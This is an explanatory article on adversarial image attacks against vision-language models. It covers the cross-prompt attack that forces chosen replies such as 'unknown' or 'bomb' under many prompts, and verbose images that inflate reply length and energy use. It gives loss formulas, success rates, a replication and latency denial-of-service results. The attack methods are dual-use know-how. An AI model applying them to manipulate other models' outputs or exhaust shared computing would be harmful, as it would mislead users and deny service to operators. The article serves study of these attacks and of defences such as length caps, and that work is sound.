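# The Torr Vision Group's adversarial image attacks on vision-language models

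## Adversarial images and attacks on running cost before 2024

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text, such as a question, and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and help inspect medical scans. Two papers from 2024 showed that an attacker can control much of what such a model writes by slightly changing the image's pixels. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single image can make a model give the same attacker-chosen answer to many different questions. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) described images that make a model write far longer replies than usual, so the model takes more time and energy to run.

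Both papers have authors from the Torr Vision Group, a University of Oxford research group named after Philip Torr. All four authors of the first paper (Haochen Luo, Jindong Gu, Fengyuan Liu and Torr) belonged to the group. The second paper was mainly the work of researchers in China. Its first author, Kuofeng Gao, and Shu-Tao Xia were at Tsinghua University, while Yang Bai, Zhifeng Li and Wei Liu worked at the technology company Tencent. Gu and Torr were its Oxford authors. Both papers appeared in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, which listed the first paper as a spotlight poster.

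Most of the machinery in the two papers is older, and some of it dates from 2013.

### How a vision-language model writes a reply

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical vision-language model into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. BLIP-2, a Salesforce Research model attacked in both 2024 papers, keeps these parts separate. Li, Li and colleagues (*BLIP-2*, 2023) trained it on images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 150,528 numbers per image. The image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into a list of vectors; one of the encoders in BLIP-2 produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A connecting module then condenses this list to 32 vectors, and a last layer converts them to the format the language model uses for words.

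The language model receives the 32 image vectors, followed by the user's text, the prompt. Li and colleagues call the image vectors "soft visual prompts".

The reply comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written:

p(reply) = p(y₁ | image, prompt) × p(y₂ | y₁, image, prompt) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, image, prompt) × …

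The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy choice) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a maximum length set by the operator. Within that limit, the reply's length is not fixed in advance, and it determines most of the computing time and energy used. When Gao and colleagues measured energy use and response time in vision-language models, both rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens.

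An attacker can change an image in very small steps, which text does not allow. Text tokens come from a finite list, so any change to a prompt is a jump from one token to another. Pixel values lie on a scale fine enough to treat as continuous, and every step from the pixels to the token probabilities is differentiable. Anyone who holds the model's weights can therefore compute a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the probability of a chosen reply would change if each of the image's 150,528 numbers rose slightly. Developers use the same calculation, backpropagation, to adjust a model's weights during training. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

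### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a neural network misclassify it. The paper treated the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest perturbation r to an image x such that the network assigns a given wrong label l to x + r and every pixel stays in its legal range. Szegedy and colleagues used this method to alter correctly classified photographs. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to the eye, but AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every example shown in the paper an ostrich.

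Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Much smaller perturbations, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why this is possible in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They considered a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total therefore grows with the size of the image, even though each input still shifts by only ε. Suppose m is 0.01 and each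 of 150,528 inputs moves by 1/255, one step on the usual pixel scale. The sum then moves by about 5.9, whereas changing one input would move it by about 0.00004. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, follows from this argument. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and shifts each pixel's value by ε in that direction. One step with ε at 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised a simple digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. That ε is large, but the digit images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. On colour photographs, a shift of 0.007 was enough to change a large classifier's label.

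The perturbation limit, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Luo and colleagues used a limit of 16/255, so each value could rise or fall by up to 16. The limit is an imperfect proxy for invisibility, since the same change may be more noticeable on a clear sky than on gravel.

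### Projected gradient descent

Both 2024 papers search for their perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small signed steps where the fast gradient sign method takes a single large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's robustness. An attacker who wants a particular output first defines a loss, a number that falls as that output becomes more probable. Each round then applies

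new image = Clip(current image − α × sign(gradient of the loss))

where α is the step size and Clip pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted value. An attacker who only wants to spoil the correct answer uses the loss of that answer and a plus sign.

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100 and a limit of 16/255, so its permitted range is 84 to 116. Suppose also that raising the pixel lowers the loss, and that the step size is 6, chosen here for easy arithmetic. The first step raises the pixel to 106 and the second to 112. The third would raise it to 118, so clipping sets it to 116. It stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 110. Clipping always measures from the original 100, not the latest value, so the total change cannot exceed 16 however many steps the attack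 runs. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 can move only between 234 and 255.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were small classifiers, so the result applies to vision-language models only by analogy. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

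### Access and transfer

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has the weights, and black-box when the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Commercial services generally keep their weights private, so how widely a gradient attack works in practice depends largely on transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model also works on another.

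Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between models, including models with different numbers of layers and models trained on separate halves of the data. Among their digit classifiers, examples that always fooled the network they were made for fooled other networks between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a hardened digit classifier that kept 89% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 95% against transferred ones. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the two figures were 46% and 64%.

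By 2023 researchers also knew of transfer across images and across tasks, both of which Luo and colleagues review. In 2017 two teams showed that one perturbation can mislead a classifier when an attacker adds it to many different images. Others found that an image made to fool a classifier could also fool an object detector, a system that locates things in a picture.

None of this work had to deal with prompts, because older vision models were designed for a fixed task and only the image varied. The user of a vision-language model sets the task with each prompt, which might ask for a caption, a category or the colour of a car. Someone who plants an altered image on a web page usually cannot know what a visitor will ask about it, and a perturbation computed for one question might fail on another. The cross-prompt attack of Luo and colleagues addresses this problem.

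### Attacks on running cost

The attacks described so far make a model's output wrong, which in computer security is called damaging its integrity. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) contrast these with attacks on availability, which make a system too slow or too expensive to use but may leave its answers correct. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests. A neural network can be attacked with a single request of normal size that triggers an abnormal amount of computation, and limiting the number of requests does not prevent this.

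*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea for neural networks and describes two attacks, one of which uses gradients and applies to images. Many units in a neural network output exactly zero for a given input, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The image attack searches for an image that raises the units' outputs (activation values) across all layers at once, which leaves fewer zeros to skip. In a simulation of such a chip, it raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1 to 3% over natural images, and the differences on ordinary graphics processors were too small to measure reliably. A classifier performs the same sequence of operations on every image, so an attacker has little room to increase its energy use.

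The other attack, on text, was much stronger. Because one cannot differentiate through a choice of words, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It started with random inputs, measured the energy or time each consumed, kept the top tenth, recombined and mutated them, and repeated the process. The search found strings that break into unusually many tokens and cause translation models to produce very long outputs. For one English-to-German model, 15-character inputs found this way used about 31 times the energy of natural ones. The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without access to its weights, and response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase compares the slowest input they found with the average for ordinary text, so it overstates the typical slowdown, but the service did return translations thousands of characters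 long for 50-character inputs.

In *NICGSlowDown*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) used image perturbations to make models produce long outputs. They attacked four small captioning models, each with an image encoder and a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that wrote the caption token by token. A caption ends when the end-of-sequence token appears, so the attack alters the image to lower that token's score at every position.

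Lowering that score is not enough, because each token depends on those before it. If a caption still begins "a dog runs on the grass", the sentence is complete and ending there remains natural, however the attacker changes the image. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss. It also lowers the score of the currently most probable token at each position, so that the caption departs from its original wording and stopping point.

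The largest increase in the number of tokens was 484%. Response time for the same model rose less, by 290% on a GPU and 199% on a CPU. The paper's abstract gives the 484% as an increase in latency, but its results table shows that it is an increase in the number of steps taken to generate the caption. The team capped captions at 60 tokens. Extending a ten-token caption to that cap would be a 500% increase, so the attack may have come close to the maximum the set-up allowed. The captions also became nearly worthless as descriptions. Every experiment was white-box, and the team did not test whether the images transferred to other models.

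The second term of the loss, which lowers the scores of the tokens that the model currently writes, is harder to use on large vision-language models than on these captioners. A captioner that always takes the most probable token writes the same caption each time for the same image, so the tokens to target are fixed. Vision-language models commonly sample, so the same image may yield "a dog runs on the grass" in one run and "two animals in a park" in the next. Successive gradient steps then target different sentences, and the finished image has to work on a reply that the attacker has never seen. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason why the older loss suits such models badly, though they were able to run both NICGSlowDown and the activation-raising sponge attack on them for comparison. Their verbose images still delay the end-of-sequence token, but they replaced the term that depends on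 particular words.

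## One image that misleads a model under many prompts

Luo and colleagues studied whether one altered image can mislead a vision-language model whatever the user asks about it, a property they call cross-prompt transferability. Most of their experiments use targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a text, such as "unknown", and tries to make the model reply with it to every prompt. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker only wants the reply to differ from the one the model gives for the original image.

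They compared their own method with two simpler ones. Single-P runs projected gradient descent with one prompt, such as "Is there a plant in the image?", to make "unknown" the model's answer. Multi-P uses a list of k prompts and looks for the image perturbation δᵥ with the lowest total loss:

min over δᵥ of the sum, for i = 1 to k, of L(f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₜⁱ), T)

Here xᵥ is the original image, xₜⁱ is the i-th prompt, f is the model, T is the target text and L is the loss on T.

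### The cross-prompt attack

Multi-P fits the image to the prompts on its list, but users may type others. The cross-prompt attack, or CroPA, therefore perturbs the prompts as well while it searches for the image. Words do not allow small changes. However, a language model first converts each token to a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker who holds the weights can shift those numbers as gradually as pixel values. CroPA's objective is

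min over δᵥ, max over δₜ, of L(f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₜ + δₜ), T)

where δₜ is the change to the prompt's embedding. The two perturbations pull in opposite directions. The image perturbation lowers the loss on the target text, and the prompt perturbation raises it by moving the prompt towards versions on which the current image fails. The image then has to improve on those versions too. Once the search ends, the attacker discards δₜ. The user types an ordinary prompt, and only the image carries the attack.

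An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose an attacker has two prompts and must choose between two altered images, and a user will later type a third prompt. Image A has losses of 0.1 and 0.1 on the attacker's prompts and 3.0 on the user's. Image B has losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A has the lower average loss on the attacker's prompts, 0.1 against 0.65. But if the target is a single token, a loss of 3.0 means the model gives it a probability of only about 5%, so A will probably fail on the user's prompt. B's worst loss, 0.9, corresponds to about 41%, which may be enough to make the target the most likely reply. An attacker who could judge each image by its worst loss across all three prompts would choose B. CroPA has no access to the user's prompt, so it uses the shifted embeddings as a stand-in for prompts that are missing from the list.

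CroPA only approximates this worst case. In each round it draws a prompt at random from the list and takes one step of projected gradient descent on the image. Less often, it also moves that prompt's embedding one step in the direction that raises the loss. The pseudocode in the paper computes both gradients with the original prompt, so the prompt perturbation would have no effect on the image. This is probably a mistake, since the formula and the written description both include the perturbed prompt.

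### Results on the attacked models

Luo and colleagues used photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, to attack three open models: BLIP-2, its successor InstructBLIP, and OpenFlamingo-9B, a public reimplementation of DeepMind's Flamingo. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) give the exact OpenFlamingo version in their code repository, *CroPA_ICLR24*. That version is now labelled "deprecated".

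The prompts were of four kinds: general questions that suit any picture, questions about the particular picture, requests for a category and requests for a caption. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and Multi-P and CroPA each had ten prompts to work with. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and a targeted attempt succeeded only if the reply matched the target text exactly. The team chose "unknown" as the main target because it is not a common answer in such tasks. Averaged over three runs, the success rates on OpenFlamingo were:

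| Kind of prompt | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Questions about the particular picture | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Requests for a category | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Requests for a caption | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Average of the four kinds | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement from Single-P to CroPA comes from using more than one prompt. CroPA's further gain over Multi-P is largest on general questions. On captions the gain is only 0.03, and about two thirds of CroPA's attempts still failed. On BLIP-2, however, CroPA did almost as well on captions (0.84) as it did overall (0.86), while Multi-P reached 0.71 overall.

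The stronger evidence for CroPA comes from tests with more prompts. On OpenFlamingo, Multi-P stopped improving at around ten prompts and scored 0.60 with 100, while CroPA rose to 0.77. CroPA reached 0.70 with only five prompts, so giving Multi-P more prompts does not make up for its lack of prompt perturbation. CroPA also outperformed Multi-P (0.70 against 0.54) when the prompt included two extra example images that were absent during the search.

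CroPA's advantage over Multi-P depends on how much the attacker may change the image. At a limit of 8/255, CroPA's overall rate was 0.45 and Multi-P's was 0.39, but Multi-P did better on classification and captioning. Doubling the limit from 16/255 to 32/255 raised CroPA's rate only from 0.74 to 0.75.

Success also varied with the target text. CroPA's overall success rate on OpenFlamingo was 0.87 for "metaphor", 0.83 for "I am sorry", 0.71 for "very good" and 0.55 for "not sure". Luo and colleagues infer that neither the meaning of the text nor its length or frequency determines the result. Consistent with this, "not sure", a natural thing to say about a picture, had a lower rate than "metaphor", and "I need a new phone" had a rate of 0.79, compared with 0.45 for the shorter "I cannot answer". But about a dozen short phrases are too few to rule out such effects, and the paper offers no other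 explanation for the differences.

### Why perturbing the prompt helps

Luo and colleagues attribute CroPA's advantage to its coverage of the embedding space. They averaged the token embeddings of each prompt and plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. The perturbed prompts hardly overlapped with the originals, and one set of prompts together with its perturbed versions covered a wider area than two sets of ordinary prompts. The team also found that the real token nearest to each perturbed embedding was always the original token. The perturbed prompts are therefore close to real text in the embedding space, but no text produces them exactly, so Multi-P could not include them however many written prompts it used.

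The plot is weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts areas and distances. The paper's appendix has more direct evidence from a variant that updates image and prompt equally often. The team varied the size of the prompt's steps, and a step of 0.001 gave the highest success rate, even though some smaller steps led to a lower final loss. Images optimised against harder prompts did better on ordinary prompts afterwards, as the min-max objective would predict. At 0.01, however, the search failed to converge. Updating the prompt less often than the image makes the method more tolerant of large steps, and on OpenFlamingo it raised the overall success rate slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74.

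### The 2025 replication

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee reran the experiments with the original code. For "unknown" on OpenFlamingo, they obtained 0.29 with Single-P, 0.61 with Multi-P and 0.77 with CroPA, close to the original 0.22, 0.62 and 0.74.

They tested four claims and marked all of them as reproduced:

- CroPA works across different target texts. It beat Multi-P overall on all six texts, although its success rate for "not sure" on captions was 0.001, where Luo and colleagues had reported 0.17.
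- CroPA does best whatever the number of prompts. This held on OpenFlamingo.
- CroPA's success rate rises with the number of steps. This held for the overall rate, but the rates for individual tasks were unstable, even with the same code and parameters.
- CroPA keeps its lead when the prompt includes example images. It did, by 0.66 to 0.57, but its success rate on captions fell from 0.42 to 0.03, a far steeper drop than the original 0.34 to 0.26.

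The team reused the original code and settings, so its results are good evidence that the published numbers are real but weaker evidence that the method works in other conditions. The team had to fix errors in the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP code itself and could not reach the original team.

The study's abstract also mentions experiments on LLaVA, a model that feeds image vectors more directly into its language model. Mittal and colleagues made the images on the other models rather than attacking LLaVA directly, and counted any wrong answer from LLaVA as a success, whether or not it matched the target text. CroPA images made on BLIP-2 succeeded in 30% of cases, and those made on OpenFlamingo in 4%.

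CroPA also takes a lot of time and memory. Altering 50 images took over six hours and used 95% of the memory on a 48 GB graphics processor. At more than seven minutes per image, the delay would matter little for planting one picture on a popular website, but would be a serious obstacle to altering a whole photo library.

Mittal and colleagues then tried three extensions, which *CroPA++* presents as a single improved attack:

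- **A better starting point.** An image generator draws a picture of the target text, such as a bomb. Before CroPA begins, the attacker adjusts the perturbation so that the image encoder's output for the photograph resembles its output for the drawing.
- **An extra term in the loss.** This term pulls certain vectors inside the image encoder towards those that the drawing produces. With "bomb" as the target, it raised the success rate from 0.84 to 0.97 on BLIP-2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 on OpenFlamingo.
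- **One perturbation for many images.** The attacker trains on blends of several photographs. In a non-targeted test on new images, the best blending method raised success from 0.44 to 0.71.

The evidence for the better starting point seems to mix results from two models. Mittal and colleagues report that this starting point raised the rate for "unknown" on BLIP-2 from 0.77 to 0.90. But for this target and for "I am sorry", the CroPA and Multi-P figures in their BLIP-2 table match those in their OpenFlamingo table to four decimal places. The gain is much smaller when measured against the 0.86 that Luo and colleagues had reported for CroPA on BLIP-2.

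Another group has applied the min-max idea to medical models. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) also perturbs the text during the search, but alters the image's frequency components (the coarse and fine patterns that make up a picture) instead of changing pixels directly. Across three medical models and four sets of questions, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline.

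### What counts as a success

Luo and colleagues ask in their abstract whether one image can mislead a model given "a thousand different prompts". The appendix lists about 350: 188 questions, 78 requests for a category and 85 requests for a caption. This count excludes the image-specific questions, which come from an existing dataset. Many of the listed prompts are close paraphrases, such as a dozen ways to ask for a label, and nearly all are a single short sentence. The experiments therefore support a claim about a few hundred simple prompts, but don't show how well the attack would work with long instructions or in a conversation.

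The replies were also short. The replication limited the model to at most five tokens and used another setting that favoured brief answers. Making a model write "unknown" under these conditions seems easier than controlling a whole paragraph, which neither team attempted.

The non-targeted results need more caution because any change in wording counts as a success. If the model describes the original photograph as "a dog on the grass" and the altered one as "a dog standing on grass", the attack counts as a success even though the caption is still correct. With 100 prompts, CroPA's success rate on this test was 0.81, against 0.68 for Multi-P. The figures for Single-P suggest that the loose measure matters. On captions, Single-P succeeded 76% of the time in the non-targeted test and 5% of the time when it had to produce "unknown". Some of the changed captions were surely wrong, but the score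 doesn't distinguish them from harmless rewording. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped, but the paper does not report one.

Luo and colleagues also used "suicide", "kidnap" and "bomb" as target texts, with success rates of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.84. They describe these as harmful instructions and relate the result to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce material it has been trained to refuse. The comparison is weak, because a model that prints the word "bomb" has not explained how to build one, and the experiment did not test whether CroPA can overcome a refusal. The experiment does show that the attack works about as well with alarming words as with neutral ones. That could cause a different kind of harm, for instance if a platform used such a model to screen users' photographs.

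### Hiding private details in photographs

Luo and colleagues also suggest that people could protect themselves by adding a CroPA perturbation to their own pictures before posting them, so that a model answers "unknown" when a stranger asks for the address or gender of the person shown.

CroPA's ability to carry over to new prompts makes it a stronger attack than Multi-P but a less selective way to protect privacy, because it blocks harmless questions along with intrusive ones. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, measured this on BLIP-2 with 200 photographs, 240 questions about private matters such as names, ages and locations, and 190 ordinary questions. When they ran CroPA with private questions only, the model answered 91% of them with "unknown", but it kept its original answer, or one very close to it, for only 55% of the ordinary questions. Multi-P blocked fewer private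 questions (84%) but left 82% of the ordinary answers intact.

An attacker's loss function can include the answers that should stay the same, which largely solves the problem on a known model. Bai and colleagues added ordinary questions to the search, with the model's original answers as targets, and reached 93% on private questions and 92% on ordinary ones. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with 522 photographs. The share of private questions that BLIP-2 answered fell from 77% to 24%, while the share for other questions fell only from 95% to 91%. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) instead hide chosen regions of a photograph from the model and leave the rest readable.

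Visible perturbations are another obstacle, because someone who wants to share a good picture may be bothered by changes that are acceptable in a laboratory test. In *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, Zhang (2026) considers earlier methods inadequate in practice because they visibly degrade the image.

The most serious problem is that someone who posts a photograph does not choose which model a stranger will use on it. Bai and colleagues tried their BLIP-2 images on other models, counting any changed answer to a private question as a success. CroPA's success rate dropped to 47% on InstructBLIP, 37% on MiniGPT-4 and 14% on LLaVA-1.5. Their own method did little better, at 54%, 37% and 10%. Someone looking for private details could try several models, and then newer ones for as long as the picture stays online.

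## Images that make a model write too much

Verbose images are designed to make a model's reply longer, so that it takes more energy and time to produce. Unlike the cross-prompt attack, they give the attacker little control over what the reply says. When Gao and colleagues tested BLIP-2, an ordinary photograph produced a caption of about 9 tokens, which took 0.39 seconds and 16 joules (J) on one graphics processor. The average verbose image produced 227 tokens and took 8 seconds and 322 J. Each extra token used about 1.4 J.

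### The three losses

A reply's length is a whole number that depends on random sampling, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Gao and colleagues instead combined three losses that do have gradients. In the formulas below, N is the number of tokens in the current reply.

The first loss is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token:

L₁ = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of pᵢ(end)

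The attack covers every position because the attacker cannot know where a sampled reply will stop. If the model ended its reply with the same probability p at each position, replies would average 1/p tokens. Cutting p from 10% to 0.4% would lengthen the average reply from 10 tokens to 250.

Real probabilities are less even, and stopping stays likely after a complete sentence. The other two losses therefore push the reply away from its usual wording, as NICGSlowDown's second term did, but without targeting particular words. One of them makes the model less certain about every token:

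L₂ = the sum, for i = 1 to N, of KL(pᵢ, uniform)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability distribution at position i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the divergence from a uniform distribution is 1.22 if the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, but only 0.05 if it gives one token 40% and the others 20% each. Lowering L₂ therefore raises the probability of unlikely continuations.

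The last loss concerns the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes internally for each token:

L₃ = −‖[g₁; g₂; …; g_N]‖∗

The brackets denote the matrix formed by stacking the hidden states g₁ to g_N. Its rank is the number of independent directions the vectors cover, so a high rank means a varied reply. Maximising rank is computationally intractable, so the team used the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a stand-in. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0) have rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 1.41, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 2. The stand-in is imperfect because doubling the length of every vector doubles the norm but leaves the rank unchanged.

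These losses differ in size and fall at different speeds, so the search adjusts their weights at every step. It scales each loss to the size of L₂ and divides the result by a × ln(t) + b, where t is the step number and a and b are constants for that loss. Momentum smooths the changes by making each new weight 90% of the old one plus 10% of the newly calculated one. The published values of a and b for L₂ are both zero, which would mean dividing by zero. For L₁, a is 10 and b is −20, which would make the weight negative for the first seven steps and favour shorter replies. The team's code therefore probably differs from the printed formula.

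Gao and colleagues tested the three losses separately and together on BLIP-2. L₁ alone produced 119 tokens, L₂ alone 140 and L₃ alone 104. Pairs produced between 151 and 178, and all three together produced 227. L₂, the indirect uncertainty loss, did better than L₁, which targets the end-of-sequence token directly. This supports the idea that a model must depart from its usual sentence before it will write at length. The weighting mattered about as much as the choice of losses, since all three together produced only 152 tokens without the decay and momentum. The method is also sensitive to its constants. Raising b for L₂ from 0 to 0.1 cut the average to 132 tokens. The team picked the constants that gave the longest replies on BLIP-2, so the results for that model may be somewhat inflated.

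### Results on four models

The main experiment used 1,000 images from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The perturbation limit was 8/255, half the one in most of the CroPA experiments, and the search ran for 1,000 steps. Four open models captioned the images, with replies capped at 512 tokens. They sampled each token from the likeliest candidates that together held 90% of the probability. The average lengths on MS-COCO, in tokens, were:

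| Model | Original image | NICGSlowDown | Verbose image | Verbose ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 179.4 | 318.7 | 31.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 103.5 | 226.7 | 25.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 93.7 | 140.4 | 2.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 232.8 | 321.4 | 7.1 |
| Average | 32.0 | 152.4 | 251.8 | 7.87 |

The paper's headline figure for MS-COCO, 7.87 times, is the ratio of the two averages in the last row, and none of the four models is especially close to it. BLIP and BLIP-2 normally write one short caption, so even a moderately long reply is many times longer. InstructBLIP already wrote 64 tokens about an ordinary photograph, and the attack only doubled that. MiniGPT-4 had the largest absolute increases in response time, from 10 to 67 seconds, and energy use, from 330 to 2,113 J. On ImageNet the headline ratio was 8.56.

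Random noise of the same size left the output lengths almost unchanged, so the effect comes from the optimised perturbation. The attack also worked with other ways of choosing tokens. BLIP-2 wrote 324 tokens when it always took the most probable one and 437 with beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once. The attack also lengthened replies that are normally short. When BLIP-2 answered questions about images, its replies grew from 6 tokens to 272.

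Most verbose images led to very long replies, but many led to short ones, with few in between. BLIP's replies averaged 319 tokens, with a standard deviation of 208. If every BLIP reply had been either 10 tokens long or at the 512-token cap, about 62% would have had to reach the cap to produce that average. Gao and colleagues read the short replies and found two kinds. Sometimes the attack failed, mainly on BLIP and BLIP-2. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, instead tended to apologise and decline to describe the image.

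Long replies also contained more invented objects. On MS-COCO, the share of mentioned objects not in the picture rose from 11% to 80% on BLIP, from 12% to 52% on BLIP-2, from 24% to 56% on InstructBLIP and from 19% to 47% on MiniGPT-4. The team used another model to identify the objects in each picture, and its mistakes may account for some of these errors, but not for increases this large. In one example, BLIP-2 correctly described a boy looking at a bird, but after the attack it added a crocodile, an old man, a wife and a dog. Gu and colleagues point out that attacks that raise running costs can escape notice when the answers stay correct. Verbose images are easier to notice because anyone who reads the reply can see that something has gone wrong.

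### What an attack costs the attacker

Making one verbose image for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and 67,231 J. Each time the victim's model processed the image, it used about 305 J more than it would have for the original photograph. The image must therefore be used about 220 times before the extra energy exceeds the energy used to make it. When the search had run for only 100 steps instead of 1,000, it had used 6,594 J, and the image made the model write 70 tokens and use an extra 119 J each time. That image would reach the same point after about 55 uses.

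Breaking even on energy is a poor guide to whether an attack is worthwhile, though, because the 67,231 J are less than 0.02 kilowatt-hours, which costs very little for anyone with a suitable graphics processor. Getting a model to process the image often enough to matter is harder. Gao and colleagues suggest sending many copies at once, as in an ordinary denial-of-service attack. But a service that charges by the token would bill the attacker for the long replies, and its operator could recognise identical files. An attacker who plants the image on a busy web page avoids the bill, because other people's requests send the image to the model.

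### Whether to cap the length of replies

Gao and colleagues say that lowering the cap on reply length is an infeasible defence because users want replies of very different lengths. MiniGPT-4 produced 10 tokens when they asked for one sentence about a photograph, 223 when they asked for details, and 552 when they asked for as much detail as possible. They also say that providers have been raising their limits to make their services more useful.

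The group's measurements show that capping reply length greatly reduces the energy a verbose image can use. On BLIP-2, a verbose image used 91 J with a cap of 128 tokens, 164 J with 256, 322 J with 512 and 586 J with 1,024. The average reply was between 41% and 48% of the cap. Lowering the cap from 1,024 tokens to 128 cut energy use by about 85%, and would not have affected BLIP-2's normal captions, which are about 8 tokens long. Even at 128 tokens, a verbose image used nearly seven times as much energy as an ordinary one, but the extra energy per request was small.

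A length cap is therefore harder to justify for a general-purpose assistant than for a tool with a narrow job. A service that only writes captions can set a low limit with almost no effect on its users. An assistant that must also write long reports needs a higher limit, although it could apply a lower one when someone asks for a single sentence. Gu and colleagues treat length caps as one form of "work budget", a limit on how much computation an input may trigger, and warn that such budgets can make a system less useful or less fair to some users.

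*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives 65,000 output tokens as the maximum for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, more than 60 times the highest cap that Gao and colleagues tried. A verbose image that worked on such a model could use up far more computation, but the experiments on BLIP-2 cannot show whether a model would keep writing for that long.

### When long replies slow down other users

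Gao and colleagues timed requests one at a time. Their results show how much of the operator's computing time a verbose image uses, but a denial of service must also affect other users. Wang and colleagues tested for that effect with text attacks on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers.

Older servers processed requests in fixed groups, and everyone in a group waited for the longest reply. vLLM uses continuous batching, which adds a token to every active reply at each step and starts a waiting request when a reply ends, so a very long reply occupies one place without holding up the rest. Wang and colleagues sent requests to the language model Qwen3-8B, 50 to 75% of them from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

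The team concludes from this that attacks on reply length are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their main comparison does not support so broad a claim. In it, LoopLLM raised the average wait for a first token on the same model from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests waited about a minute or more. ExtendAttack, which induces long chains of reasoning, raised the average wait on Google's Gemma3-12B from 0.13 to 10.6 seconds.

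Memory probably accounts for the difference. A server stores intermediate results for every token of every active reply, so long replies fill the graphics processor's memory. While there is room, continuous batching protects other users. Once the memory is full, new requests queue, and vLLM interrupts some active replies and later recomputes their stored results. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that fills the memory with long replies, then sends shorter requests to keep the server at its limit. With ordinary-looking text prompts, it raised the average wait on Qwen3-8B to 11 seconds, at a slightly lower cost to the attacker than LoopLLM.

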